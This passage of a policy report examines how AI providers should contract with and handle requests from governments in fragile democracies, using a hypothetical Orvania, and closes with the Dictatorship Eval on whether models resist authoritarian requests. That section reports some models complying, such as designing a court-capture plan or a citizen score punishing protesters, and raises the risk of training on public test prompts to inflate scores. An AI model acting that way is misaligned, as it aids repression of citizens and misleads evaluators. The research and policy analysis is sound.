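American contracts have the same problem. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War allows "all lawful purposes". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US agencies may lawfully buy personal information from data brokers, and that analysing large amounts of it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. Days after the deal, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced added wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" and the Department accepts that this prohibits deliberate tracking with purchased data.

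The digital rights group EFF objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" because the US government has long maintained that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally, while monitoring foreigners. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law, argues similarly in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that because "domestic surveillance" is undefined, compliance may depend on how an agency describes a task instead of on what the system does. One solution is to require the client to log and account for any information the model produces about an identifiable resident, whatever the purpose of the search.

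The word "mass" in bans on mass surveillance is also unclear. According to Windows Central, the data that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) held on Microsoft's servers grew from about 400 terabytes in July 2025 to almost 1,400 in January 2026. Microsoft prohibits mass surveillance and said it did not believe ICE was engaged in it. Storage volume alone can't prove otherwise, but Microsoft is deciding what counts as "mass" while earning revenue from ICE.

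Vague limits can also be unfair to the client. The Decoder reports that Anthropic declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because it prohibits "domestic surveillance". Two senior officials complained that Anthropic had not defined the term and could apply it selectively. A ministry in a fragile democracy could fairly make the same complaint about a foreign company, so precise definitions protect both sides.

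### The clauses

The table applies eight clauses to Orvania's clinic assistant. The last column shows how much less effective each clause becomes if the model runs on a classified network or on the ministry's own machines.

| Clause | Terms for the clinics | Who could enforce it | If the provider can't see the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named agencies | Only the health ministry and its 240 clinics may use the assistant or receive its output | Provider, by controlling accounts | Only an inspection or a whistleblower would reveal another user |
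| Named uses | Looking up treatment guidelines and writing visit notes | Provider, by checking samples of requests; commissioner | Limits built into the product work until someone removes them |
| No passing on access | Nobody may resell the assistant or connect it to another agency's systems | Provider against the contractor; contractor against the ministry | An inspector would have to check the network |
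| Logs | The system records each user, request and answer, and any attempt to alter the record | Whoever holds a copy | The ministry may hold the only copy |
| Oversight access | The data protection commissioner may inspect without warning | Commissioner, if she keeps her powers | This becomes the main safeguard |
| Notice of new uses | The ministry gives 60 days' notice of any new function, data source or agency | Provider, by refusing | The provider can ask questions when the ministry needs an update |
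| Suspension | The provider may suspend one use or agency without stopping the rest | Provider, by cutting off access | The provider can withhold updates, but the installed model keeps working |
| Change of government | Exceptions expire unless the provider renews them, and the logs remain | Provider, commissioner and new government | The outgoing government could destroy the logs |

The list of agencies has to cover who receives the output as well as who submits requests. In the social media system that the provider refused, the prime minister's press office would have received a daily report without logging in. OpenAI's American agreement also shows why the contract itself should state which agencies are excluded. OpenAI reported that the Department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The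 contract language OpenAI published contains no such exclusion.

A list of permitted uses requires the client to ask for any others, while "all lawful uses" allows everything legal by default. According to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026), OpenAI could not add restrictions of its own when the Pentagon sought ChatGPT on those terms for an internal AI service. Officials will reasonably object that they can't foresee everything they will need, so the provider should answer requests for new uses quickly.

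Intermediaries make all of this harder to enforce. Claude reached American classified networks through a system run by the contractor Palantir, and Tillipman points out that in such cases the developer's agreement with the government may not fully determine how officials use the model. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a supplier's rights also depend on which purchasing route the American government uses, and that the most common route treats AI as ordinary commercial software. In Orvania, a local software firm would hold the contract with the ministry. The provider should require the firm to copy every clause into that contract and to give the commissioner a direct right to enforce them, because in many legal systems outsiders can't sue under a contract unless its terms allow it.

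For sensitive work, the best substitute for trust is to keep the model on servers that the provider controls. OpenAI's classified agreement allows only cloud deployment. OpenAI runs its own safeguards around the model, including classifiers that look for misuse, and staff with security clearances take part. Tillipman considers this potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it can block a prohibited use as it happens. But she asks which term would prevail if the safeguards blocked a lawful use. A January 2026 memo by Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The agency that buys for civilian departments has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's policies. A provider should not accept such a clause in a country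 where the incumbent controls the law, and its contract should state that the safeguards take priority.

If a ministry insists on running the model itself, the provider should refuse any use whose safeguards depend on the provider seeing the requests. For lower-risk work, the provider can require the system to send a copy of its logs to an oversight body. Clinic logs contain medical details, so the oversight body's copy needs as much protection as the originals. Otherwise, an incumbent could get patient notes from that body.

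Suspension usually comes late, even though it looks like the provider's strongest power. Tillipman explains that under ordinary American federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute must generally keep working and seek compensation afterwards. She also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. Even a successful suspension may not end the abuse. Within days of The Guardian exposing an Israeli military unit's store of recorded Palestinian phone calls, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the country where it was stored, according to an extract that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre published. Lawfare reports that by the time Microsoft cut off services, Israeli military officials were telling local journalists that they had already backed up the data. A contract should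 therefore let the provider act without warning when the harm is severe, and forbid the client to move or delete evidence during an investigation. In the clinics, the provider could stop the note-writing function and leave the treatment guidelines available, so that patients don't suffer for the ministry's breach.

A new government normally inherits the contract terms its predecessor negotiated. If the provider granted an exception because of one government's record, that exception should expire a few months after new leaders take office unless the provider reviews and renews it. Someone outside the ministry should keep copies of the logs, because an incumbent who has lost an election has a strong motive to delete them.

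New laws can change a contract's meaning even if the same party stays in power. OpenAI says that its American agreement refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen the limits. Tillipman cautions that outsiders cannot assess how this works without the full text. Such a clause would be valuable in a fragile democracy, but in Orvania it would also preserve the four-month-old offence of publishing false statements about officials. A better clause would let new laws narrow the permitted uses but not widen them. Laws and governments can also improve. The Washington Blade reports that Hungarian police approved the 2026 Pride march after a new government took office.

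None of these clauses helps if the agreement is a non-binding memorandum of understanding, as many national partnerships are. The provider should sign a contract before it gives any agency access.

### Help for oversight bodies

Several of the clauses depend on auditors or commissioners who can make sense of the logs. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a programme that promised them $5 million over a year to try to supply that ability. It plans to test review tools that will, where feasible, also work with other companies' models. OpenAI argues, correctly, that small teams with paper-era methods can't review systems that operate at machine speed.

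The money is modest, at one fortieth of the maximum value of OpenAI's 2025 defence contract. Some of it will be credits for OpenAI's own services, which cost the company less than cash and could make auditors depend on the company whose product they are supposed to examine. OpenAI has described the recipients only as "democratic government oversight bodies", without naming countries or explaining how it will decide which bodies qualify.

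Orvania's data protection commissioner is the kind of official the programme could help most. But if the prime minister replaced her with a party loyalist, the loyalist could use the same tools to inspect the clinic assistant, ignore the police searches in its logs and declare it safe. The journalists' union could not challenge that verdict, because only authorised government officials will see the evidence and findings. Support from a well-known American company might even make the verdict more convincing.

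OpenAI could reduce this risk by asking whether an oversight body has recently ruled against its government and whether the government complied. It could require a public summary of each review and stop its support if the government dismissed the body's independent members. In a country where the incumbent controls some institutions but not others, OpenAI could help a court or an opposition-led committee instead. Its principles leave it a lot of discretion. Where oversight is weak, OpenAI says, the rules may have to change before it supplies a model, but in other cases "carefully structured engagement" can begin first. Starting before the rules change is risky if the government does not intend to strengthen oversight. Even then, surviving logs could let a later commissioner investigate what a loyalist predecessor ignored.

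### Secret exceptions

Critics argue that private exceptions undermine public policies. A person reading Anthropic's ban on tracking people can't tell whether it applies to the police in their country, and victims can't cite terms they have never seen. The state can do people more harm than most other users can, yet it is the customer most likely to get an exception. EFF says secret agreements and technical assurances are no substitute for enforceable legal limits and transparency.

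The public can learn little about American defence contracts with AI companies. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site The Intercept had to sue to get the pages, many of which the government had heavily redacted. One document described models for national security use that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request.

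The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI said that it had rejected the wording in a draft, and the Department said that no active contract contains it. Their account is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the Department completely redacted the matching section of the later classified agreement. In a country without a freedom of information law, or without judges willing to enforce one, the public would probably never have learned of the clause.

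The companies have reasons for making exceptions. Anthropic says its general policy balances useful and harmful uses, and applying it unchanged to some government work would upset that balance. Its rules on tracking people, for example, would hinder much ordinary foreign intelligence work. OpenAI argues that the US military needs strong models and that its layered safeguards protect people better than a usage policy alone. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. According to Fortune (2026), it can also argue that refusing the "any lawful purpose" wording carries legal and business risks, and that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Anthropic's blacklisting is evidence of those risks. Security agencies have their own reason for secrecy, since a detailed list of permitted uses could show their targets what to avoid.

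These are good reasons to have exceptions and to keep operational details secret, but not to hide that an exception exists. OpenAI published key paragraphs of an agreement for classified systems, and within days of the criticism it had negotiated stricter wording. Tillipman thinks this is a poor way to make rules, since a chief executive's social media posts took the place of public lawmaking. But critics could object to "all lawful purposes" only because they had seen it. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's muddled explanations that week raised further questions, and the company has still not published the full contract.

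For every exception it grants a government, a provider could publish the country, the type of agency, the rule it has relaxed, the body that oversees the work and the date the exception ends. None of this would reveal an investigation or a source. Journalists in a fragile democracy would at least know which promises no longer covered them and which official to question. If a ministry won't let its citizens know about an exception it wants, the provider should hold it to the standard policy.

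## Handling requests from those in power during an election

Orvania's election was 14 months away when the provider approved the clinic assistant. As the vote approaches, requests will come from people who had no part in that contract, such as the prime minister's campaign manager, a judge or the telecommunications regulator. Some won't be customers, because a government that has never bought anything from a provider can still demand that the provider's public chatbot stop giving a particular answer.

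The provider has to separate requests that help the state run the vote from requests that help the incumbent win it. It can apply three tests. The first is whether the request is a valid legal order, which means it is in writing, cites a law that gives its issuer the authority, and identifies the account, answer or service it covers. The second is whether the issuer is independent, which means it is a court or commission that has recently ruled against the government and had its ruling obeyed. The third is whether the provider would respond in the same way if the opposition had made the request.

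### Seven kinds of request

| Request | Default answer | What could change it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign material made with a ministry's staff, data or account | Refuse | Nothing; the party can open its own account on the same terms as its rivals | The provider's elections lead |
| Profiling voters | Refuse | The electoral commission may check the roll for duplicates if all parties can inspect the method and the results | Elections lead and a privacy lawyer |
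| Removing criticism, or answers about opponents | Refuse, but correct factual errors whoever reports them | An independent court's order about a specific statement, or an independent body's rule that binds all candidates alike | Heads of policy and legal affairs |
| User data | Refuse | An independent court's order that names the account and a crime other than expressing an opinion | Headquarters lawyers and a human rights specialist |
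| Blocking a rival's account or tool | Refuse, and treat the complaint as a tip | The provider's own evidence of a breach for which it would also ban the ruling party | Investigators, then an executive with no sales role |
| Cutting off service | Refuse | A binding order, and then only for the place and period it covers | Chief executive |
| Accurate voting information | Help | Doubts about the commission's independence, or official sources that contradict each other | Elections lead |

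Requests for campaign material are the easiest to refuse, because opposition parties have no ministry account to make them from. If a press officer at Orvania's health ministry asks the clinic assistant to write a text message to patients thanking the prime minister for their new clinic, the provider should refuse. A reminder to bring children for vaccination is ordinary public information, and an election is no reason to stop it. A leaflet about new clinics, sent three weeks before the vote, falls between these two cases. Many countries restrict government advertising before an election, so the provider can ask the electoral commission whether local rules allow the leaflet.

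Requests for user data can do the most serious harm. In Orvania, where "false statements about officials" are now a crime, a judge could lawfully order the provider to name a user who had asked a chatbot to help write a post about a minister. The user could go to prison, and the provider could not undo the disclosure. Deleting conversations sooner would leave less to hand over, but the provider also needs those records to find misuse, so it should decide before the campaign starts how long to keep them.

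A complaint about a rival's account may be justified, as the false stories supporting Bangladesh's Awami League showed. The provider should investigate it like any other tip and look for the same conduct by the ruling party. It should also give the account holder a quick appeal, because winning one after polling day does little for an opposition party.

As in vetting, nobody who depends on the sale should decide these cases. Nor should an employee who lives in the country, because the government could punish them for the answer.

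### What the companies' election rules allow

OpenAI has the stricter rule on campaigning. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and attempts to discourage voting. A help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning more narrowly, as creating or distributing campaign messages at scale. A campaign may use the models to summarise polls, plan events or draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use them to produce mass emails and posts, run a public chatbot, or decide which voter should receive which message. It also may not use them to tailor messages to groups of voters, even if a human checks each one. These limits apply to every user, including ministries.

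Anthropic has instead loosened its rules. It used to prohibit all campaign and lobbying content, but users complained that this hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced the ban with narrower ones on deception, disruption and the targeting of voters, effective 15 September 2025. The elections section of the current policy no longer mentions targeting. It prohibits mass messages that hide their artificial origin, content that falsely appears to come from a candidate or election authority, false information about parties or voting, interference with the count, and deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. A party could probably use Claude to write 10,000 posts under its own name, or to match messages to lists of its supporters, if it deceived nobody and did not track people without their consent.

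The comment campaigns in Rwanda, Ghana and the Philippines would have broken both OpenAI's rules, because of their volume, and Anthropic's, because they hid who was speaking. A limit on volume is easier to enforce, since a provider can count messages without knowing who is requesting them. But it hurts a small opposition party more than an incumbent, who can already use the state's channels. Anthropic's approach is fairer to the challenger in that respect, but it requires the provider to detect deception that mostly happens on other companies' platforms.

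Neither usage policy has a rule against campaigning at public expense. Under OpenAI's rules, a civil servant could use a ministry's account to draft the prime minister's rally speech, because a person will deliver it. The government contract therefore has to prohibit this use. In Orvania, the list of permitted uses already excludes rally speeches, since they are neither treatment guidelines nor visit notes.

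The companies' 2026 election statements mostly concern the United States. In April, in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promised American users a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information, and Brazilian users something similar later in the year. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT shows the Associated Press's live vote counts for both countries, and the company accepts no political advertising. It has also offered American voting-machine manufacturers and state election authorities free access to its models for cyber defence. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) described Google's plans, including official voting data in its Gemini chatbot and limits on misleading election images, and wrote that Google enforces its rules against misleading voters regardless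 of political affiliation.

Other companies have offered less. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reported in June that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, had no clear election policy, that Meta had published nothing about election safeguards in its AI products, and that Microsoft did not seem to have updated its plans from the previous election cycle.

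Anthropic is unusual in publishing test results. Its testers gave its models 600 election prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, and Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them. In longer simulations of influence operations, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. These tests imitate users who try to misuse a model. None of the three companies explained in its election statement what it would do if a government asked it to change an answer. Voters in Orvania would get neither the banner nor the independent vote count.

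### What became of the 2024 accord

In February 2024, technology companies announced *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* at the Munich Security Conference. The signatories, now 27, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and X. They made eight commitments, including to assess their models for risks, detect deceptive content and be open with the public about how they handle it. The accord covers AI-generated audio, video and images that fake candidates or officials or mislead people about how to vote. It does not cover comments written by a chatbot, such as those in Ghana, or government pressure on the companies themselves.

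A year later, the companies had reported on their work unevenly. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, an American research and advocacy group, reports that about 85% of signatories gave some information to Mark Warner, a US senator who had written to them, but fewer than half sent a progress report to the accord's website, and 12 answered the Brennan Center. On average, the replies covered 66.4% of the commitments. The Brennan Center relied on the companies' own accounts because the accord provided no common measures and no outside audit.

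The accord was written for the 2024 elections, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the accord's time frame had ended. The latest event on the Munich organisers' page is a round table in February 2025. In March 2026, Warner wrote to companies including Anthropic and Adobe, asking for new public commitments ahead of the US midterm elections (Warner, 2026). He wanted them to give verified news organisations and civil society groups a quick way to check whether a company's tools had made a suspicious image or recording. Such a check would be at least as useful in Orvania as in the United States, but his letter concerned American elections and he can't compel the companies to comply.

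### Pressure over what a chatbot says

Governments seldom need a new law to influence AI companies. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, sorts government methods into five types in its *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025): binding rules, softer guidance, investment, procurement and informal influence. A provider that records only legal orders will miss most of these.

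India's government used informal influence and guidance within a few days of each other. In February 2024 a journalist posted Gemini's answer to the question "Is Modi a fascist?", which said that Prime Minister Narendra Modi was accused of policies that some experts had characterised as fascist. The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, called this a direct violation of India's rules for online platforms, according to Tech Policy Press. On 1 March, about seven weeks before voting began in the general election, the IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering unreliable AI models to Indian users and to ensure that their systems did not threaten the electoral process. PTI's *Govt asks AI platforms to seek approval for deploying under-trial AI* reported that the ministry warned of criminal action against companies that did not comply.

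The ministry withdrew the permission requirement on 15 March, according to ISAS (2024), a research institute at the National University of Singapore. But Google had already yielded. South China Morning Post's *Google AI’s answer on whether Modi is ‘fascist’ sparks outrage in India* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We’ve worked quickly to address this issue." Google would have been right to correct a falsehood, but this answer reported an accusation that people had in fact made, so the test is whether Google would have changed an equivalent answer about the leader of the opposition. India is an electoral autocracy on V-Dem's scale, but a minister in any democracy can complain publicly about a chatbot, and a company that wants to keep its market there has the same reason to listen.

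A government that runs its own chatbot can change what it says without putting pressure on anyone. On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim that he had won the 2020 election. It then stopped commenting on past elections, though it still contradicted some of his other claims. The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. Officials might also have decided that a public information service should avoid electoral disputes, which would be a respectable reason if they had announced it and applied it to every party. A provider whose model runs such a service should require notice of any change to what the chatbot may discuss during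 a campaign, and the chatbot should tell users when a topic is closed to it.

In March 2026 Brazil's electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, issued rules on AI in the campaign. Under its *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), chatbots may not rank candidates, recommend them or give opinions on them, even if a user asks. Providers should have complied, because the order was lawful, treated every candidate alike and came from an independent court, which had earlier barred former president Jair Bolsonaro from office for spreading false information about the voting system. Some weeks later, *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, found that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini were still ranking candidates. ChatGPT named two politicians as the "technically" best options.

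Brazil's federal prosecution service, MPF, put election questions to seven chatbots, including Claude, in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May, and found that ranking had increased. The companies may have tried to comply and failed, since models are hard to steer on a single topic. A voter might also reasonably object to a court deciding what they can ask a chatbot in private. A company that agrees should challenge the rule openly and comply in the meantime. Other governments can cite Brazil when a provider claims to follow lawful and even-handed election rules.

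### Orders from a captured court

On 9 July 2025 a criminal court in Ankara blocked access to about 50 posts by Grok on the social network X. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reported that the authorities had accused the chatbot of insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder and religious values. Grok was also criticised elsewhere that week for antisemitic posts. xAI replied that it was removing inappropriate posts and had taken action against hate speech, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). In its reply, xAI did not distinguish hate speech, which it had good reason to delete in any country, from insults to a president.

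In September another court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, citing national security and public order. Nazli (2025) reported in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* that nobody had yet applied the order. In two months the demand had grown from about 50 posts to everything Grok published on X. V-Dem classifies Türkiye as an electoral autocracy. The country was not holding a national election at the time, but two months before the July ruling, X had blocked the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed opposition candidate for president, after a court order. Courts can use the same kind of order against a chatbot that answers questions about a candidate.

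Insisting on a court order is still worthwhile. By Nazli's account, Turkish bodies blocked roughly 310,000 web addresses in 2024, and courts were responsible for only 938 of them. The telecommunications authority blocked about 250,000 and the football federation 50,120. A provider that accepted only court orders would have had a reason to refuse almost all such requests, though it would still have had to deal with the political ones that reached a judge.

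Captured courts often apply laws that look ordinary. *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) summarises research on 12 countries and regions whose governments often use existing laws, such as those on national security or propaganda against the state, to control the output of AI models. A provider therefore can't recognise a bad order from its legal basis alone and has to look at who benefits from it.

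Suppose a judge appointed last month by Orvania's prime minister orders the provider to stop its public chatbot from mentioning a corruption allegation against a minister. The provider should check the order with a local lawyer and appeal if it can. If it has to comply in the meantime, it should withhold only the statement the order covers, only inside Orvania, and tell users that a court required the omission. It should also publish the order unless the law forbids it. People in Orvania can then find the allegation elsewhere, and the provider can restore the answer if the appeal succeeds.

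A provider should refuse some orders even when they come from a court with formal authority, because it could not undo the harm after the election. These include orders to identify a critic or to remove a rival's tool on polling day. The company may be fined or lose access to the country for refusing, and it should accept that risk before the campaign begins.

The provider needs stricter standards only when a court order concerns the incumbent's critics or opponents. Orvania's courts may be reliable on fraud or unpaid rent, and the provider can obey those rulings without question. A foreign company therefore doesn't have to evaluate every judge in the country.

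### Threats to local staff

Russia forced Apple and Google to remove an opposition app during its parliamentary election in September 2021. Allies of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny had built the app for "smart voting", which recommended the candidate most likely to beat the ruling party in each district. According to Meduza (2021), an independent Russian news site, the state censor first ordered the companies on 19 August to disable the app because of its links to Navalny's outlawed foundation. On 16 September it threatened them with large fines. Both companies removed the app from their Russian stores the next day, as three days of voting began.

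The government had also threatened the companies' staff. Fortune (2021) reported that the head of a parliamentary committee had said publicly that they could face criminal charges. A person close to Google told the magazine that officials had threatened to imprison Google's local employees, and sources told The New York Times that the authorities had named specific individuals. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, cited similar accounts from AFP. The accounts of private threats rely on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with the public threat. The Kremlin welcomed the removal as compliance with the law, and a US senator called it indefensible.

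Russia was an electoral autocracy, and nobody expected its ruling party to lose. The case still matters for fragile democracies because the method takes few resources. A government that can arrest two employees can control a company whose market value exceeds the country's GDP. If the threat is real and the employees can't leave, the company should comply, because it has no right to make staff go to prison for its principles. It should explain why as soon as that is safe, and reverse the decision once the employees are out of danger.

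The companies had more choice in August. Four weeks passed between the first order and the vote, enough time to offer staff and their families a stay abroad, though some would have had good reasons to remain. Before any order arrives, a provider can avoid giving employees in the country the technical power to block an account or change an answer, and can state publicly that headquarters makes these decisions. It should also ask staff privately whether they want to be elsewhere during the campaign, without treating a refusal as consent to the risk. These steps won't deter a government that wants hostages, but a local manager who cannot comply is a less useful target.

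### Cutting off service

Uganda, another electoral autocracy, voted on 15 January 2026. On 1 January Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, disabled its connections there at the regulator's request, according to the Internet Society. The request had a legal basis on paper because Starlink's local company had no licence, according to Developing Telecoms' *Starlink shuts down access to its satellite internet service in Uganda* (2026). The Standard (2026) reported that officials denied issuing any directive to prepare for a blackout, and that the opposition leader Bobi Wine appealed to Musk. On 13 January the regulator ordered every mobile operator and internet provider to suspend access. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for immediate restoration, citing the constitutional right to information.

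Uganda's internet blackout lasted about four days, during which the electoral commission declared President Yoweri Museveni the winner. WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X remained blocked when the connection returned, according to measurements in OONI's *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election*. Kigongo (2026) reported in *Uganda* that two lawyers sued the regulator and the main operators, MTN and Airtel. An operator that obeys a shutdown order can therefore be sued for it.

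None of these orders concerned an AI company, but they would affect one. A missing licence gives a government a lawful reason to switch off a service whenever it chooses, so a provider should settle its licences and registrations well before the campaign. A chatbot is also useless in a blackout, so if Orvania's electoral commission wants to tell people where to vote, the provider should help it prepare posters, radio scripts and text messages too. Nurses should be able to read the treatment guidelines offline.

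### From 90 days before the vote to the certified result

The provider can prepare for most of these demands on a fixed timetable. Starting ninety days before the election is a convention, but it leaves enough time to test a model in the local languages and move staff. If the incumbent calls a snap election, the provider should start on the day of the announcement.

| Time | What the provider does |
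|---|---|
| 90 days before | Freezes new usage exceptions and new functions for government clients. Reviews any it granted in the past six months. Opens a single channel for requests, with a named person and a deputy outside the country. |
| 75 days | Gives the electoral commission and every registered party the same written briefing: the rules, the channel and how to appeal. Asks the commission for official dates and polling places. |
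| 60 days | Tests election answers in every main language, with local reviewers from different political backgrounds. Offers staff the chance to leave. Retains a local lawyer. |
| 30 days | Repeats the tests. Publishes the rules it will apply to requests from the government. |
| 14 days | Stops changing election answers except to correct errors. Has someone able to decide at any hour. |
| Final days and polling day | Applies any legal limits on campaigning to all parties. Sends voters to official sources and warns them if those sources disagree. |
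| Count | Attributes every result to whoever announced it. |
| Certified result, after legal challenges | Lifts the freeze. Publishes the log within 30 days. |

A freeze can hurt people, so safety corrections should continue. If a drug turns out to be dangerous, Orvania's nurses need the new guideline at once. Any other exception should require the chief executive's approval and a public notice. A government that knows the timetable will submit its requests on day 91, so the provider has to review recent exceptions as well.

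A single channel for government requests prevents officials from taking a request to a sales manager after the legal team has refused it. Employees who get a call from a minister's office should forward it and say nothing else. The channel also protects the government from contractors or party workers who pretend to speak for it.

Contact with opposition parties carries some risk because an incumbent may call a private meeting foreign interference. Russian officials accused Apple and Google of meddling in the election merely for offering the opposition's app. Giving all parties the same written briefing and publishing it makes that charge harder to sustain. The provider also needs to know which election rules apply on which dates. In Brazil, according to the newspaper O Popular (2026), nobody may publish new AI-made content showing a candidate in the days around the vote, even without paying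 to promote it.

The provider should log every request from a public official or political party, including phone calls and hints about a contract. Each entry should give the date, the office that asked, the legal ground if any, the answer and the title of the person who gave it. The provider should leave out users' names and keep a copy outside the country. Publishing the log after the result protects staff and any genuine investigation, but voters won't see it before they vote. The provider should therefore disclose at once any request it grants against a candidate or party, unless a court forbids it.

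Almost nobody else is publishing this information. Over the summer of 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its content decisions, made freedom of information requests in five countries about official pressure on chatbots. All were declined, according to *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (2026) by board member Asare-Kyei. Without a log, outsiders also can't tell whether a chatbot avoids a subject because an official asked or because of its training. Models from several major companies are already likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders, ABC News reported in July in *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

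### A disputed result

The hardest requests may come after the vote. Suppose Orvania's electoral commission announces that the prime minister has won with 50.8%. The opposition publishes photographs of tally sheets showing its candidate with 52%. The interior ministry tells the provider its chatbot must state the official result and stop repeating "lies about the count".

OpenAI tells users that election officials remain the authority on certified results. This rule is sensible in the United States and Brazil, where independent courts can hear a challenge, but in a country where the incumbent controls the election commission, it would give the incumbent the final say on the results. Anthropic's ban on false information about election security has a similar weakness, because a government ministry could cite it against anyone who alleges fraud.

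Siding with whoever alleges fraud would be no better. Bolsonaro and Trump both made false claims about elections they had run in, and a chatbot that treated every such claim as an open question would have helped them. Since a provider can't count the votes itself, it should look at whether the commission has published results for each polling station, whether observers could watch the count, and whether an independent court has heard the challenge. If all three are true, the chatbot can name the winner and mention that the loser disputes the result. If not, it should give both the commission's and the opposition's figures, attribute each to its source, and state what evidence each side has published.

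The provider also has a client whose right to office is in doubt. It should keep the clinics running on the existing terms, since patients need them whoever won. If the interior ministry asks for a tool to identify people "inciting unrest", the freeze still applies, and the provider would have refused the request even without it. If both candidates form a government and each claims the health ministry, the provider should accept no new instructions from either until the courts rule.

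## How models respond to authoritarian requests

In Orvania, the provider's staff would refuse to build the interior ministry a tool for identifying people "inciting unrest". But an official could open an ordinary account that evening and ask the model for the same thing, and the model would answer before any employee knew. A model's own refusals apply to every request, including those that come through a reseller or on a classified network that the provider can't see. They can also prevent the model from writing the first file, which the official would already have by the time the provider banned the account.

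The threat reports include cases in which Claude refused such requests and others in which it complied, but they don't show how often a model refuses. To measure this, researchers write a set of requests, give it to several models and calculate each model's refusal rate, the share of requests it declines.

### The Dictatorship Eval

In March 2026, the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall described in *The Dictatorship Eval* what he considers the first systematic test of whether leading models resist authoritarian requests. He wrote 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian rulers, such as mass surveillance, disinformation and the persecution of dissidents. Some involve AI companies instead of governments, for example a request to search user data for the company's critics.

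Hall tested five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, and V3.2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5, rotating so that no model scored its own. A score of 4 or 5 counted as resistance, meaning the model refused or at least resisted the harmful part of the request.

Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted all direct requests and Gemini resisted most, but Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. GPT-5.4 declined to build a system that would disrupt protests and identify their organisers by facial recognition. Grok designed a court reform that would end judicial independence while appearing to modernise the courts. DeepSeek produced a "Civic Responsibility Score" that would reward citizens for sharing government content and punish them for joining unauthorised protests. Either plan could help an incumbent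 weaken a democracy while keeping its outward forms.

Resistance nearly vanished in all five models when they had to infer the purpose of a request from its context. This matters more for government work than the results on direct requests, because few officials describe their own plans as repression.

Hall had not yet checked the AI judges against human raters, and lenient judges would make every model look more resistant than it is. He also thanked a group of Anthropic employees for comments on the project, and Anthropic's model did well on direct requests. But he has published every prompt and response, so readers can check the scores for favouritism.

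### Newer models

Because the prompts are public, a company can train a model on them and raise its score without making the model any better at recognising repression. Hall's test influenced Anthropic's own safety work within about two months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the model's safety tests, credits Hall's eval as the inspiration for a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy". The measure covers election tampering, politically motivated surveillance or censorship by governments, and coup planning, including the *autogolpe*, in which a leader already in office seizes unlawful powers. Anthropic had other models play users and developers in about 2,600 simulated investigations, then had a judge model score the answers.

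In his newsletter, Free Systems, Hall welcomed the news and wrote that Opus 4.8 had improved on its predecessor. He also said that Anthropic was using his eval to train its models as well as test them. The system card describes only testing, and it shows the scores in a chart without giving the figures. If Anthropic did train on the published scenarios, good results on them would prove little. Hall wants new scenarios that stay secret until the test, and he wants OpenAI and Google to use them too.

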